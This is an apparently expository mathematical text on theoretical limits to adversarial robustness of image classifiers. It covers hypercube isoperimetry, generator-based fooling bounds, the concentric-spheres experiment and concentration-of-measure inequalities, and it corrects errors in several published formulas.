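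| 0.50 | 1.52 | 1.25 | 1 |

Much less is known in higher dimensions. *On the Isoperimetric Profile of the Hypercube* (Glaudo, 2023) lists two established cases: balls around the corners are best for sufficiently small volumes, and a slab is best at exactly half the volume. *An explicit dimension-free isoperimetric plateau in the cube* (Yu, 2026) extends the slab result to volumes within 6.25 × 10^{-12} of one half, in every dimension.

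These results apply to very small budgets. For larger ones, the shape with the smallest expansion also depends on ε, as two ways of cutting a high-dimensional cube in half show. If the cut is parallel to a face, the expansion of one half has volume 0.5 + ε until it fills the cube. If the cut is perpendicular to the long diagonal, the expansion has volume about Φ(√12·ε), because the position of a random point along that diagonal is nearly normal with standard deviation 1/√12. The cut parallel to a face gives the smaller expansion at ε = 0.25 (75% against 81%), but the other cut does at ε = 0.5 (96% against 100%).

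### Mapping Gaussian data to the cube

Shafahi and colleagues obtain a bound for the cube without knowing its extremal sets. They map Gaussian data to uniform data one coordinate at a time:

T(z) = (Φ(z₁), ..., Φ(z_d)).

If z₁ is a standard normal variable, Φ(z₁) is uniform between 0 and 1, because Φ(z₁) is at most t exactly when z₁ is at most Φ^{-1}(t), which has probability t. T therefore turns N(0, I) into the uniform distribution on the cube. The slope of Φ is the normal density, which is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. T is therefore Lipschitz with constant 1/√(2π), meaning that it shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5.

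The last step is the same as for Gaussian data with unequal variances, with T in place of Σ^{1/2} and its Lipschitz constant 1/√(2π) in place of √λ₁. Since the points that T sends into C have a Gaussian probability equal to the volume of C, this step gives

vol(C^ε) ≥ Φ(Φ^{-1}(vol C) + √(2π)·ε).

The table compares this bound with the two cuts described above, for a region with half the cube's volume.

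| Volume of the ε-expansion | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for every region | 59.9% | 73.5% | 89.5% | 99.4% |
| Cut parallel to a face | 60% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Cut across the long diagonal, high dimension | 64% | 81% | 96% | 99.97% |

The bound is nearly tight for small budgets and regions that fill half the cube. Glaudo proves that only the half-cube attains the bound's small-ε form. At other volumes, a gap between the bound and the true minimum remains however large d becomes, whereas the corresponding gap on a suitably scaled sphere closes as the dimension grows.

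As in the Gaussian case, a fixed budget becomes small relative to the inputs as the dimension grows. In the 3,072-dimensional cube that contains CIFAR-10 images, two random points are typically √(3072/6), or 22.6, apart. A budget of 1 is less than a twentieth of this distance, yet it lets the attacker reach any given half of the cube from at least 99.4% of all points.

The theorem for classes that are not uniform follows as on the sphere. Choose a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume, and let U_c be the highest density of that class, the uniform density being 1. With probability at least

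1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

a random input from the class is one that the classifier already mislabels or one that has a different label within Euclidean distance ε. The fraction is a standard upper bound on 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε), the volume that the expansion can miss.

Shafahi and colleagues print exp(−2πε²) in this theorem, but the correct exponent is −πε², as in their introduction. They misquote the bound on the normal tail in their appendix. The diagonal cut is a counterexample to the printed formula. At ε = 1.5 in high dimension, its expansion misses about 1.0 × 10^{-7} of the cube, but the printed formula would allow at most 7.7 × 10^{-8}.

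### When the density factor decides the result

U_c equals 1 only if the pixels of a class are independent and uniform over their whole range. Suppose instead that each of 3,072 pixels is independent and uniform on half of its range, from 0 to ½. The density doubles with every pixel, so U_c = 2^3072. The theorem gives no guarantee until the exponential term falls below 1/U_c, which requires an ε of about 26 (18 with the exponent as printed). Two random inputs from this class are only about 11 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 26 could replace the whole image with an unrelated one.

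The guarantee is weak here because a robust classifier can exist. Suppose a second class has every pixel uniform between ½ and 1, and a flat border perpendicular to the long diagonal lies halfway between the classes. The distance from an input to this border has mean √3072/4, or 13.9, and standard deviation 0.14. At a budget of 13, almost no input is vulnerable.

No classifier can do much better on these two classes. Adding ½ to every pixel turns a random input of the first class into a random input of the second. The midpoint between the two inputs is 13.9 from each and can have only one label, so the attacker can fool the classifier on at least one of them. The adversarial error at this budget is therefore at least 50% for every classifier. The theorem's threshold of 26 is about twice the true one, but its conclusion that small perturbations need not exist is correct.

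A classifier that makes some errors on the first class is much easier to attack. The class fills a cube of side ½, so the volume inequality applies to it once all lengths are doubled. If the classifier mislabels 1% of the class, at least half of the class lies within 2.33/(2√(2π)), or 0.46, of an error. This bound uses the error rate on the class instead of the density factor, and it is less than a fiftieth of the threshold of 26.

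Shafahi and colleagues note that images may lie on lower-dimensional surfaces, where the density is infinite. Adding a little random noise to every pixel makes the density finite, so the theorem applies to the noisy images, but the resulting factor may still be far too large for the bound to be useful. They also consider giving the classifier an extra "don't know" label. This can shrink the volume assigned to real classes enough that the theorem no longer guarantees adversarial examples, but an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region.

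*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) constructs a case on the sphere in which the density factor is infinite and a simple classifier is robust. The density of one class rises so steeply towards a point P that the distance from P is uniform between 0 and 0.1. The other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The classifier is a half-space whose border meets the sphere at distance 0.1 from P. At a budget of 0.01, an attacker can move only a tenth of the first class across the border, in any dimension. In high dimension, almost all of the second class lies near the equator, taking P as the pole, which is too far from the border for the attacker to move it across.

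They also prove that a robust classifier needs at least one class to be concentrated in a tiny part of its own decision region. If the data lie inside the unit ball, at least ε from its surface, and the classifier's adversarial error is at most δ, then for at least one class the safe inputs have probability at least 1 − δ. The ε-expansion of this safe set must fit inside the region with that class's label. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds the volume of an expansion from below, the safe set occupies at most a share (1 − ε)^d of the region's volume. For d = 500 and ε = 0.2, this share is below 10^{-48}. Concentration is not sufficient for robustness, since two classes may be concentrated in the same small set.

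### The concentric-spheres experiment

Gilmer and colleagues tested how close trained networks come to an isoperimetric limit, using generated data whose exact distribution and correct labels they knew. Each input is a random point on one of two equally likely concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier must decide which sphere the point came from.

Labelling an input by whether its length is below 1.15 separates the classes perfectly and is fairly robust. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, prove that the lowest possible adversarial error at budget ε equals the probability mass that must be removed from the data to leave the classes 2ε apart. The spheres are already 0.3 apart, so the lowest possible adversarial error is zero for budgets up to 0.15.

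The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues concerns classifiers that make some errors on the inner sphere. Let E be the set of these errors. Among all error sets of a given size, a cap has the largest average distance from a random point of the sphere to the nearest error. This follows from Lévy's inequality: the average distance is the integral over all budgets of the share that the expansion misses, and a cap maximises that share at every budget. Each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so for small error rates the largest possible average distance is about

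Φ^{-1}(1 − μ(E)) / √d,

where μ(E) is the error rate on the inner sphere. For d = 500, this is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.21 at one in a million. Reducing the errors ten-thousandfold only about doubles the distance.

In their first experiment, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million fresh test points, half from each sphere. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, returning to the sphere after each step so that every altered input still belonged to its class. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With an error rate of one in 10 million, the average distance could be at most 0.23. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the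 search eventually found no errors, though some may still have existed.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors close to most inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of 500 perpendicular directions, and it is perfect only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients fell outside this range. A random input has a small component in every direction, so the errors in the coefficients average out and the label is almost always correct, but an attacker can cause a misclassification by moving the input towards the directions with the worst coefficients. With unlimited training data, the same network reached a perfect solution, so the misclassifications were not inevitable for this task.

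To compare networks with the theoretical limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using four random starts for each combination of three architectures and five training-set sizes. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters. At several stages of training, they estimated the error rate from a million random points, and the average distance to the nearest error by running 1,000 search steps from each of 100 starting points. They left out networks that made no errors on the million points.

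All the measured distances were close to the maximum for the observed error rate, whatever the architecture. A few were slightly above it, which the theorem rules out for the true distances. Gilmer and colleagues attribute this to noise in the estimates. A search that misses the nearest error overestimates the distance, so the true distances may be somewhat farther below the maximum than the measured ones.

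Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, on the spheres dataset, a classifier can become much more robust only by making fewer errors. They did not extend this conclusion to real images. On MNIST, an ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to the nearest error of about 1.3. A network trained on adversarial examples had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but an estimated distance of 5.0. They expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller but thought the improvement was probably real. A defender can therefore gain robustness on MNIST without reducing the error rate, whereas the networks trained on the spheres had almost no room to do so. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that a similar limit might still apply to natural images at higher levels of robustness, in which case further progress would require better accuracy on unseen data.

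## Data produced by a smooth generator from Gaussian noise

The proofs for unequal variances and for the cube both treat the data as Gaussian noise passed through a function that stretches distances by at most a known factor. Fawzi and colleagues treat images the same way. They assume that every image is g(z), where z is a random vector from N(0, I) in n dimensions and g is a generator, in practice a neural network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The vector z is called a latent vector, and its space is the latent space. In their experiments n is 100, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has dimension d = 3,072.

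The generator must also be smooth, meaning that latent vectors at distance t give images at most ω(t) apart, for some increasing function ω. If ω(t) = Lt, the generator is Lipschitz with constant L. The inverse ω^{-1}(ε) is the longest latent step guaranteed to change the image by no more than ε, and it equals ε/L in the Lipschitz case.

### Carrying the Gaussian bound to images

The proof applies the earlier argument to each class in turn. Let a classifier divide the images into decision regions C₁, ..., C_K, and let a_i = Φ^{-1}(1 − μ(C_i)), so that Φ(a_i) is the total probability of the other regions. The set B_i of latent vectors whose images lie in C_i has Gaussian probability μ(C_i). By the Gaussian inequality, the vectors z in B_i that lie within ω^{-1}(ε) of some z′ in another B_j have probability at least Φ(a_i + ω^{-1}(ε)) − Φ(a_i). For each such z, g(z′) is at most ε from g(z),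 so the attacker can change the label.

Adding up the classes gives Theorem 1:

P(some image within ε has a different label) ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(a_i + ω^{-1}(ε)) − Φ(a_i)].

Dividing the i-th term by μ(C_i) gives a lower bound on the fooling rate for an attacker who starts in class i and accepts any other label. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) prove the same inequality for a single region and any Lipschitz generator, and point out that it contains neither the latent dimension nor the number of pixels.

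If no class holds more than half of the data, the sum is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω^{-1}(ε)²/2).

For a generator with Lipschitz constant L and a perturbation budget of 2L, the bound on the fooling rate is 83%. Whether 2L is small depends on the length of a typical image. If the images are rescaled so that their average length matches that of the latent vectors, about √n in n dimensions, and L is then 1, a budget of 2L is 20% of a typical image's length for n = 100 and 2% for n = 10,000. Small adversarial perturbations therefore exist for every classifier when L is much smaller than √n after this rescaling.

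### The number of classes

The full sum gives more than the simplified bound. For K equally likely classes and a Lipschitz generator, the share of inputs within reach of a different label is at least:

| Number of classes, K | ε = L/2 | ε = L | ε = 2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 68% | 95% |
| 10 | 63% | 89% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 76% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 98% | 99.98% |

With more classes, each input has more ways to change label. Unequal classes weaken the guarantee. If one of two classes holds 95% of the data, the guaranteed share of inputs that can be fooled at ε = L is 26%, compared with 68% when the classes are equal.

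Fawzi and colleagues also print a formula that shows the dependence on K, for five or more equally likely classes. It contains a slip. With s = ω^{-1}(ε), their Lemma 2 leads to

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−s²/2) · exp(−s·√(log(K²/(4π log K)))),

but the printed version has ε in place of s in the last exponential. For L above 1 this promises too much. Take g(z) = 10z and ten equally likely classes that are parallel slabs, cut along one coordinate. At a budget of 10, the only safe inputs are those more than one latent unit beyond the two outermost borders, so the attacker can change the label of 97.7% of inputs. The printed formula guarantees 99.999%, the corrected one 75%, and the sum in Theorem 1 gives 89%. The slip does not affect the paper's experiments, which use the theorem with ω(t) = t, where the two versions agree.

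### When the bound is exact

With two classes, the bound is exact if the generator stretches every distance by exactly ω and the two latent regions are half-spaces. The border between the images may still be strongly curved, because g need not be linear. Fawzi and colleagues state that equality holds more generally when the regions are linearly separable in latent space. This cannot be right for three or more classes, because equality would require every region to be a half-space, and three or more half-spaces cannot partition a space.

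Their example of a bad classifier is a checkerboard that divides latent space into unit cubes, with opposite labels on neighbouring cubes. At least a fraction 1 − (1 − t)^n of latent vectors then lies within distance t of a vector with the other label. For n = 100 and t = 0.01, this bound is 63%, compared with a fraction of 0.8% for a single flat border through the origin. They conclude that a robust classifier should have flat borders in latent space and avoid splitting a class into many separate pieces.

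### Staying on the generated data

The altered image in the proof is g(z′), which is itself an output of the generator. The theorem therefore holds even for an in-distribution attacker, who may use only generated images. An unrestricted attacker can do at least as well, and against some classifiers can do much better, because the classifier's label may change just outside the set of generated images.

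Considering unrestricted attacks, however, can tighten a bound that holds for all classifiers by at most a factor of two. Any classifier f can be turned into a new one that first replaces its input with the nearest generated image and then applies f. The two classifiers agree on generated images, so they have the same error rate and the same in-distribution robustness. Suppose an unrestricted attacker moves a generated image x to a point x′ that the new classifier labels differently, and let y be the generated image nearest to x′. Since y is no farther from x′ than x is, the triangle inequality puts y within 2‖x − x′‖ of x. The new classifier gives y the same label as x′, which differs from the label of x, so the in-distribution attacker needs a perturbation at most twice as large as the unrestricted attacker's.

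### Shared perturbations and imperfect generators

Attackers often find that a perturbation made for one network also fools another. Theorem 3 of Fawzi and colleagues concerns two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of the generated images. If each class's probability plus δ is at most one half, then with probability at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω^{-1}(ε)²/2) − 2δ,

a single perturbation of length at most ε changes both classifiers' labels. The proof expands the set of latent vectors that neither classifier assigns to class i, and then subtracts the inputs on which they disagree. Two classifiers with 2% error each disagree on at most 4% of inputs, so at a budget of 2L they share a perturbation on at least 75% of them. The two new labels may differ from each other, and an attacker who can see only one of the classifiers may find a perturbation that works on that one alone.

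Real images do not exactly follow a generator's distribution. Theorem 4 accounts for this with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one must move the images of one distribution to obtain the other. If this distance is δ and the generator is Lipschitz, the average distance from a real image to a different label is at most 0.80L + δ for two equally likely classes, 0.47L + δ for ten and 0.28L + δ for a thousand. This holds because an attacker can first move the real image to its generated counterpart, an average distance of δ, and then to a different label. The bound is useful only if δ is small compared with the norm of an image. The paper's experiments use generated images, and it reports no value of δ from them.

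### House numbers and small photographs

Fawzi and colleagues trained DCGAN, an early convolutional image generator, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which contains colour photographs of house numbers. To estimate ω, they drew 100 latent vectors and ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent from each, looking for the largest change in the image within a given latent distance. They ignored a small share of extreme vectors and subtracted that share from the guaranteed probability. They then measured the robustness of several classifiers with DeepFool, which searches for small perturbations.

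The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the inputs have a point with a different label. The first column of distances is a percentage of the typical length of a latent vector, and the other two are percentages of the typical length of an image.

| Classifier | Error rate | Latent space | In-distribution | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN: upper bound** | – | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
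| LeNet, two layers | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| **CIFAR-10: upper bound** | – | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The latent bound is the same for both datasets because it does not depend on the generator. With ten equally likely classes, a quarter of all latent vectors must lie within 0.158 of a vector with a different label, while a typical latent vector has length 10. The measured latent distances are 2.4 to 6.4 times smaller than this bound, so the Gaussian inequality gives a fairly close estimate for these classifiers.

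Most of the slack comes from mapping the bound to images. In image space, the in-distribution distances are 11 to 21 times smaller than the bound, and the unrestricted distances are 26 to 500 times smaller. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that their smoothness assumption is too conservative, because it treats every latent step as if the generator stretched it by nearly the maximum amount.

The nearest-image construction could in principle make some of these networks much more robust. The VGG network's in-distribution distance is 21 times its unrestricted distance, so the modified version would have an unrestricted distance of at least 0.24% on generated images, ten times the original. Adversarial training gave the Wide ResNet a similar tenfold gain, but raised its error rate from 3.9% to 16%.

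### How much real generators stretch

The table also allows a rough test of the premise that L is much smaller than √n. A latent change of 1.6% corresponds to an image change of up to 36% on SVHN and 10% on CIFAR-10, so after rescaling, the generators stretch distances by factors of about 22 and 6. For n = 100, √n is 10, so if this stretch continued over longer steps, a budget of 2L would be more than four times the length of a typical SVHN image and somewhat more than the length of a typical CIFAR-10 image. The theorem applies to the most vulnerable quarter of the inputs but does not show that most inputs have small adversarial perturbations.

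A large L is unavoidable when the data form well-separated clusters. Salmona and colleagues prove that a generator of two equally likely Gaussian clusters, each with standard deviation σ and with means D apart, must have

L ≥ σ · exp(D²/(8σ²)).

The thin-layer form of the Gaussian inequality implies that any region holding half of the generated data must gain at least 0.40/L in probability per unit of budget. A border halfway between the clusters runs through a gap that contains almost no data, so L must be large. It is at least 90σ for D = 6σ and at least about 270,000σ for D = 10σ. With L = 90σ, the theorem allows half of the inputs to be more than 61σ from the other label, but the halfway border leaves a typical input only 3σ away. A single constant for the whole generator exaggerates what a defender can achieve, because the extreme stretching takes place only in the gap. No Lipschitz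 generator can produce data that consist of disconnected pieces. The function ω in Theorem 1 may allow for a jump, but then the theorem gives no guarantee for budgets smaller than the jump.

Designers often limit how much a generator can stretch its input. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) notes that the large generators SAGAN and BigGAN do this in each layer with spectral normalisation. Salmona and colleagues found that this made a generator trained on two separate clusters concentrate on one of them. They also suggest that generators' success on photographs of faces may be a sign that such data have no well-separated clusters, but they consider the question open for natural images.

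Computing L exactly is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, obtain provable upper bounds on L for generators of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, including DCGANs, by enclosing all the derivatives the network can produce in a larger, simpler set. They measure distances in other norms, so their bounds cannot be used directly in Theorem 1. A search like Fawzi and colleagues' can miss the largest stretch, so their numerical bounds are estimates and could be too low.

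Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many steps. Their deterministic version, the probability flow, also maps Gaussian noise to data, so Theorem 1 applies to it if the map is smooth. *Regularity of the score function in generative models* (2025) proves that the map is Lipschitz under certain conditions on the data. However, the stability estimate in *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) allows very large amplification when the data have strongly separated clusters and little noise remains. *Iterating Consistency Models* (2026) describes how to estimate the stretch of individual denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 8,000 random pairs of points at each noise level. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have used such an estimate in the fooling bound, so the bound's published values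 are still based on generators from before 2020.

### One generator per class

Separate generators for separate classes avoid the gap between clusters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, bound the adversarial error in this setting. If class i has share p_i of the data, error rate q_i and a generator with constant L_i, the adversarial error is at least

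Σᵢ p_i · Φ(Φ^{-1}(q_i) + ε/L_i) − δ.

The constants have to hold only within a small radius of a latent vector, and δ is the probability of drawing a latent vector where they don't. The target here is the set of errors, so this bound applies only to classifiers that make some mistakes, while Theorem 1 also applies to a perfect classifier.

To estimate the constants, Zhang and colleagues compared each of 1,000 latent vectors with 2,000 random neighbours. They found values between 7.8 and 10.3 for the digits 0 to 4 in MNIST, and between 10.4 and 14.5 for five ImageNet classes produced by BigGAN. A single generator for all the MNIST digits had a constant of 27. They say this value makes the bound of Fawzi and colleagues vacuous for budgets below 3, which is true of the simplified bound. The full sum for ten equally likely classes still guarantees that 18% of inputs are within a distance of 3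 of a point with a different label.

They then trained robust classifiers on generated images and attacked them with projected gradient descent. The theoretical limits apply to classifiers with an error rate of at least 1.5% on each digit and 15% on each ImageNet class.

| Accuracy under attack | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated MNIST: theoretical limit | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
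| Generated MNIST: best trained classifier | 94.8% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| Ten generated ImageNet classes: theoretical limit | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| Ten generated ImageNet classes: best trained classifier | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |

With a budget of 3, the guaranteed minimum error on MNIST rises only from 1.5% to 2.8%, while the best classifier's error rises to 41%. Random neighbours tend to miss the direction of greatest stretch, so the true constants are probably larger, which would make the guaranteed minimum even lower.

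The real limit on robustness could be much lower than the bound. Zhang and colleagues tested this by searching for in-distribution attacks, which succeeded far less often than unrestricted ones. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier gives the perturbed image a wrong label. Under this definition, any classifier can be modified to be as robust to unrestricted attacks as it was to in-distribution ones, without the factor of two, by keeping its labels on the generated images and using the correct labels everywhere else. The limit for generated data must therefore lie between the trained classifiers' in-distribution robustness and the theoretical bound, which were close together on the ImageNet classes. This is good evidence that much more robust classifiers exist for these data, although the in-distribution search is difficult and may have missed some attacks.

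It does not follow that training can find such classifiers. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that such limits ignore the labels and so allow for error sets that no learned classifier would have. *GREAT Score* (2023) uses a generator to certify an individual classifier by computing a lower bound on its robustness over the generated data, whereas Theorem 1 gives an upper bound for all classifiers.

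### What follows if human vision is robust

Theorem 1 makes no assumption about how a classifier works, so it also applies to human vision. If a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space produced natural images, small perturbations would exist that change how people classify images, for any set of moderately sized classes. Fawzi and colleagues infer that if fooling people takes large perturbations, then no very smooth, high-dimensional generator can describe natural images. They recommend low-dimensional or non-smooth generators, and count those with a separate function for each class as non-smooth.

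The inference assumes that human vision is robust, which they describe as a common assumption, not an established fact. It also gives no reason to doubt the generators they tested, because at n = 100 the bounds are large enough to be compatible with robust vision. Pal and colleagues similarly argue that if a robust classifier exists, natural images must be concentrated on small sets, but they note that this argument is weak when most images belong to one class. If 95% of the pictures show dogs, a classifier that always outputs "dog" is robust, but its existence implies almost nothing about the data.

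Higher resolution alone does not shrink the theorem's bound on perturbation size relative to the image. For example, copying each pixel into a block of identical pixels multiplies all distances and lengths by the same factor. Yet Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that attacks on the same pictures needed less distortion at higher resolutions, across a range of network designs. When the latent dimension is fixed, this trend is consistent with Theorem 1 but does not follow from it.

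## General concentrated distributions

The bounds so far all start from a sphere or a Gaussian, for which mathematicians know the regions with the smallest ε-expansion. For most distributions these regions are unknown, but a fooling bound still holds if every region with half of the data has a small expansion that contains nearly all the data. This property is called concentration of measure. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, studied it systematically for inputs made up of many independent parts.

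### The concentration function

A metric probability space is a set of inputs with a distance between any two of them and a probability distribution μ. Its concentration function α(b) is the largest share of the data that can lie farther than b from a region holding at least half of the data:

α(b) = 1 − inf{μ(A^b) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2}.

For the Gaussian N(0, σ²I), half-spaces are extremal, so α(b) = 1 − Φ(b/σ), which is 2.3% at b = 2σ. For other distributions, an upper bound on α(b) is enough, and there are many ways to prove one without finding the extremal regions.

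Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, give an equivalent description in terms of functions. A bound on α(b) for every b also bounds the probability that a function with Lipschitz constant 1 exceeds its median by more than b, and the converse holds. The distance from an input to the nearest error is such a function, so it stays close to its median on concentrated data. This explains why Gilmer and colleagues found tightly clustered distances on their synthetic spheres.

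A Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, in which α(b) tends to zero for every fixed b > 0 as n grows. In a normal Lévy family the decay is at least as fast as

α(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂nb²),

with the same constants k₁ and k₂ in every dimension. Mahloujifar and colleagues list the unit sphere, the Gaussian rescaled to typical length 1, and the cube and the ball rescaled to diameter 1. Their list also includes less familiar spaces, such as the rotations of n-dimensional space and the orderings of n objects. The rescaling matters because it makes b a fraction of the typical size of an input.

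### Growing a small error region in two steps

The concentration function describes regions that hold at least half of the data, but a good classifier's error region is much smaller. Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the argument to these smaller regions with a theorem that uses concentration twice. Let E be the error region, with probability p > 0.

1. If α(b₁) < p, then the expansion of E by b₁ holds at least half of the data.
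2. Expanding it further by b₂ then gives a set that holds at least 1 − α(b₂) of the data.

Step 2 is the definition of α. To prove step 1, let S be the set of points farther than b₁ from E, and suppose S held more than half of the data. By the definition of α, the expansion of S by b₁ would hold at least a fraction 1 − α(b₁) of the data, which is more than 1 − p, so it would overlap E in a set of positive probability. But every point of S is more than b₁ from every point of E, so the overlap can contain only points at distance exactly b₁ from S. If the data have a density, such points have probability zero, which is a contradiction.

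For standard Gaussian data and p = 0.01, b₁ must be just above 2.33. Adding b₂ = 1.64 raises the probability of the expanded region to 95%, for a total budget of 3.97. A half-space of probability 0.01 reaches 95% at the same budget, so the two-step argument gives a tight bound here. Any looseness in such a bound comes from the estimate of α.

In a normal Lévy family, the budget that brings all but a share γ of the data within reach of an error is

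√(log(k₁/p)/(k₂n)) + √(log(k₁/γ)/(k₂n)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The first term alone reaches half of the data. The published theorem puts both logarithms under a single root, which gives a smaller number, but its proof supports only the sum of two roots. The Gaussian shows that the printed version is false. With k₁ = k₂ = 1/2, p = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, it promises 95% at a budget of 3.53σ, where the expansion of a half-space holds only 88%. The sum of two roots gives 4.94σ.

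For a fixed error rate, both terms shrink like 1/√n relative to the size of the input, where n is the dimension. A classifier can avoid this only if its error rate falls exponentially with n. For 784-dimensional Gaussian data, the error rate must be below about 10^{-44} for half of the inputs to be farther from an error than half the typical input length.

The same two steps bound the average distance to an error. The share of inputs farther than z from E is at most 1 − p for z up to b₁, and at most α(z − b₁) beyond that. Integrating over z bounds the average by (1 − p)b₁ plus the integral of α. For standard Gaussian data and p = 0.01, this bound is 2.70, while the largest possible average is 2.33, which a half-space attains.

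Mahloujifar and colleagues also apply concentration to a whole training set, treating it as a single input and measuring distance by the number of examples an attacker replaces. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm produces a bad classifier from 1% of all possible training sets of 50,000 examples. An attacker who sees the whole set can raise that share to 99% by replacing about 680 examples with other correctly labelled ones.

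### Talagrand's transport-cost inequality

Dohmatob's theorem obtains concentration from an inequality between two measures of how much a distribution ν differs from μ.

- The transport distance W₂(ν, μ) is the Wasserstein distance with a root-mean-square in place of the average. If ν and μ are piles of sand, it is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other.
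- The relative entropy D(ν‖μ) is the average, over inputs drawn from ν, of the logarithm of ν's density divided by μ's. It is zero only if the distributions are equal, and infinite if ν puts probability where μ has none.

A distribution μ satisfies the inequality T₂(c) if

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ √(2c · D(ν‖μ)) for every distribution ν.

The transport distance from μ to another distribution is at most the square root of the product of 2c and the relative entropy. When c is small, only a very unusual selection of inputs can lie far from the rest of the data.

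The standard Gaussian satisfies T₂(1) in every dimension, and no smaller constant works. If ν is the same Gaussian shifted by a vector v, all the mass moves a distance ‖v‖ and the relative entropy is ‖v‖²/2, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. For N(0, σ²I) the constant is σ², which is why Dohmatob describes √c as the noise level of the data.

### Marton's blow-up lemma

In 1986 Katalin Marton discovered that transport inequalities imply concentration. Her blow-up lemma concerns a region C of probability p > 0 under a distribution that satisfies T₂(c). For every budget ε ≥ √(2c·log(1/p)),

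μ(C^ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−(ε − √(2c·log(1/p)))² / (2c)).

The proof compares C with the complement of C^ε, the region B of all points that the attacker cannot move into C. Let q = μ(B), and assume that q > 0, since the result is trivial otherwise. Let μ_C and μ_B be the distributions of an input conditioned on falling in C and in B, respectively.

1. On C, the density of μ_C is 1/p times the density of μ. The logarithm of this ratio is the same everywhere on C, so D(μ_C‖μ) = log(1/p). In the same way, D(μ_B‖μ) = log(1/q).
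2. Every point of B is more than ε from every point of C. Any plan that turns μ_C into μ_B must therefore move all of the sand by at least ε, so W₂(μ_C, μ_B) ≥ ε.
3. W₂ obeys the triangle inequality, so going from μ_C to μ_B by way of μ is at least as long as going directly. Applying T₂(c) to each leg gives

ε ≤ W₂(μ_C, μ) + W₂(μ, μ_B) ≤ √(2c·log(1/p)) + √(2c·log(1/q)).

4. Subtract the term containing p from both sides. If ε is at least as large as that term, squaring preserves the inequality, and solving for q gives q ≤ exp(−(ε − √(2c·log(1/p)))²/(2c)). Since μ(C^ε) = 1 − q, this is the lemma.

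The lemma covers many distributions, but its bound is loose. For p = 0.01, c = 1 and ε = 4, the term containing p is 3.03, and subtracting it from ε leaves 0.97. The lemma then guarantees that μ(C^ε) is at least 0.37, while the exact Gaussian minimum is 0.95. The table compares three lower bounds on μ(C^ε) for standard Gaussian data and p = 0.01. The two-step row uses the estimate α(b) ≤ ½exp(−b²/2), and an entry of 1% means that the method gives no improvement over the trivial bound p.

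| Lower bound on μ(C^ε) | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 5 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian minimum | 37% | 75% | 95% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| Two-step theorem | 1% | 51% | 76% | 96% | 99.7% |
| Blow-up lemma | 1% | 1% | 37% | 85% | 98.8% |

To guarantee 37%, the lemma needs twice the budget that the exact inequality does.

The proof would also work with the weaker inequality T₁(c), which replaces the root-mean-square distance with the average distance. Every distribution on a bounded set satisfies T₁. If no two inputs are more than R apart, the Csiszár–Kullback–Pinsker inequality in the survey of Gozlan and Léonard gives c = R²/4. This constant is too large to be useful. For p = 0.01, the lemma would apply only to budgets of at least 1.5R, more than the distance between any two inputs.

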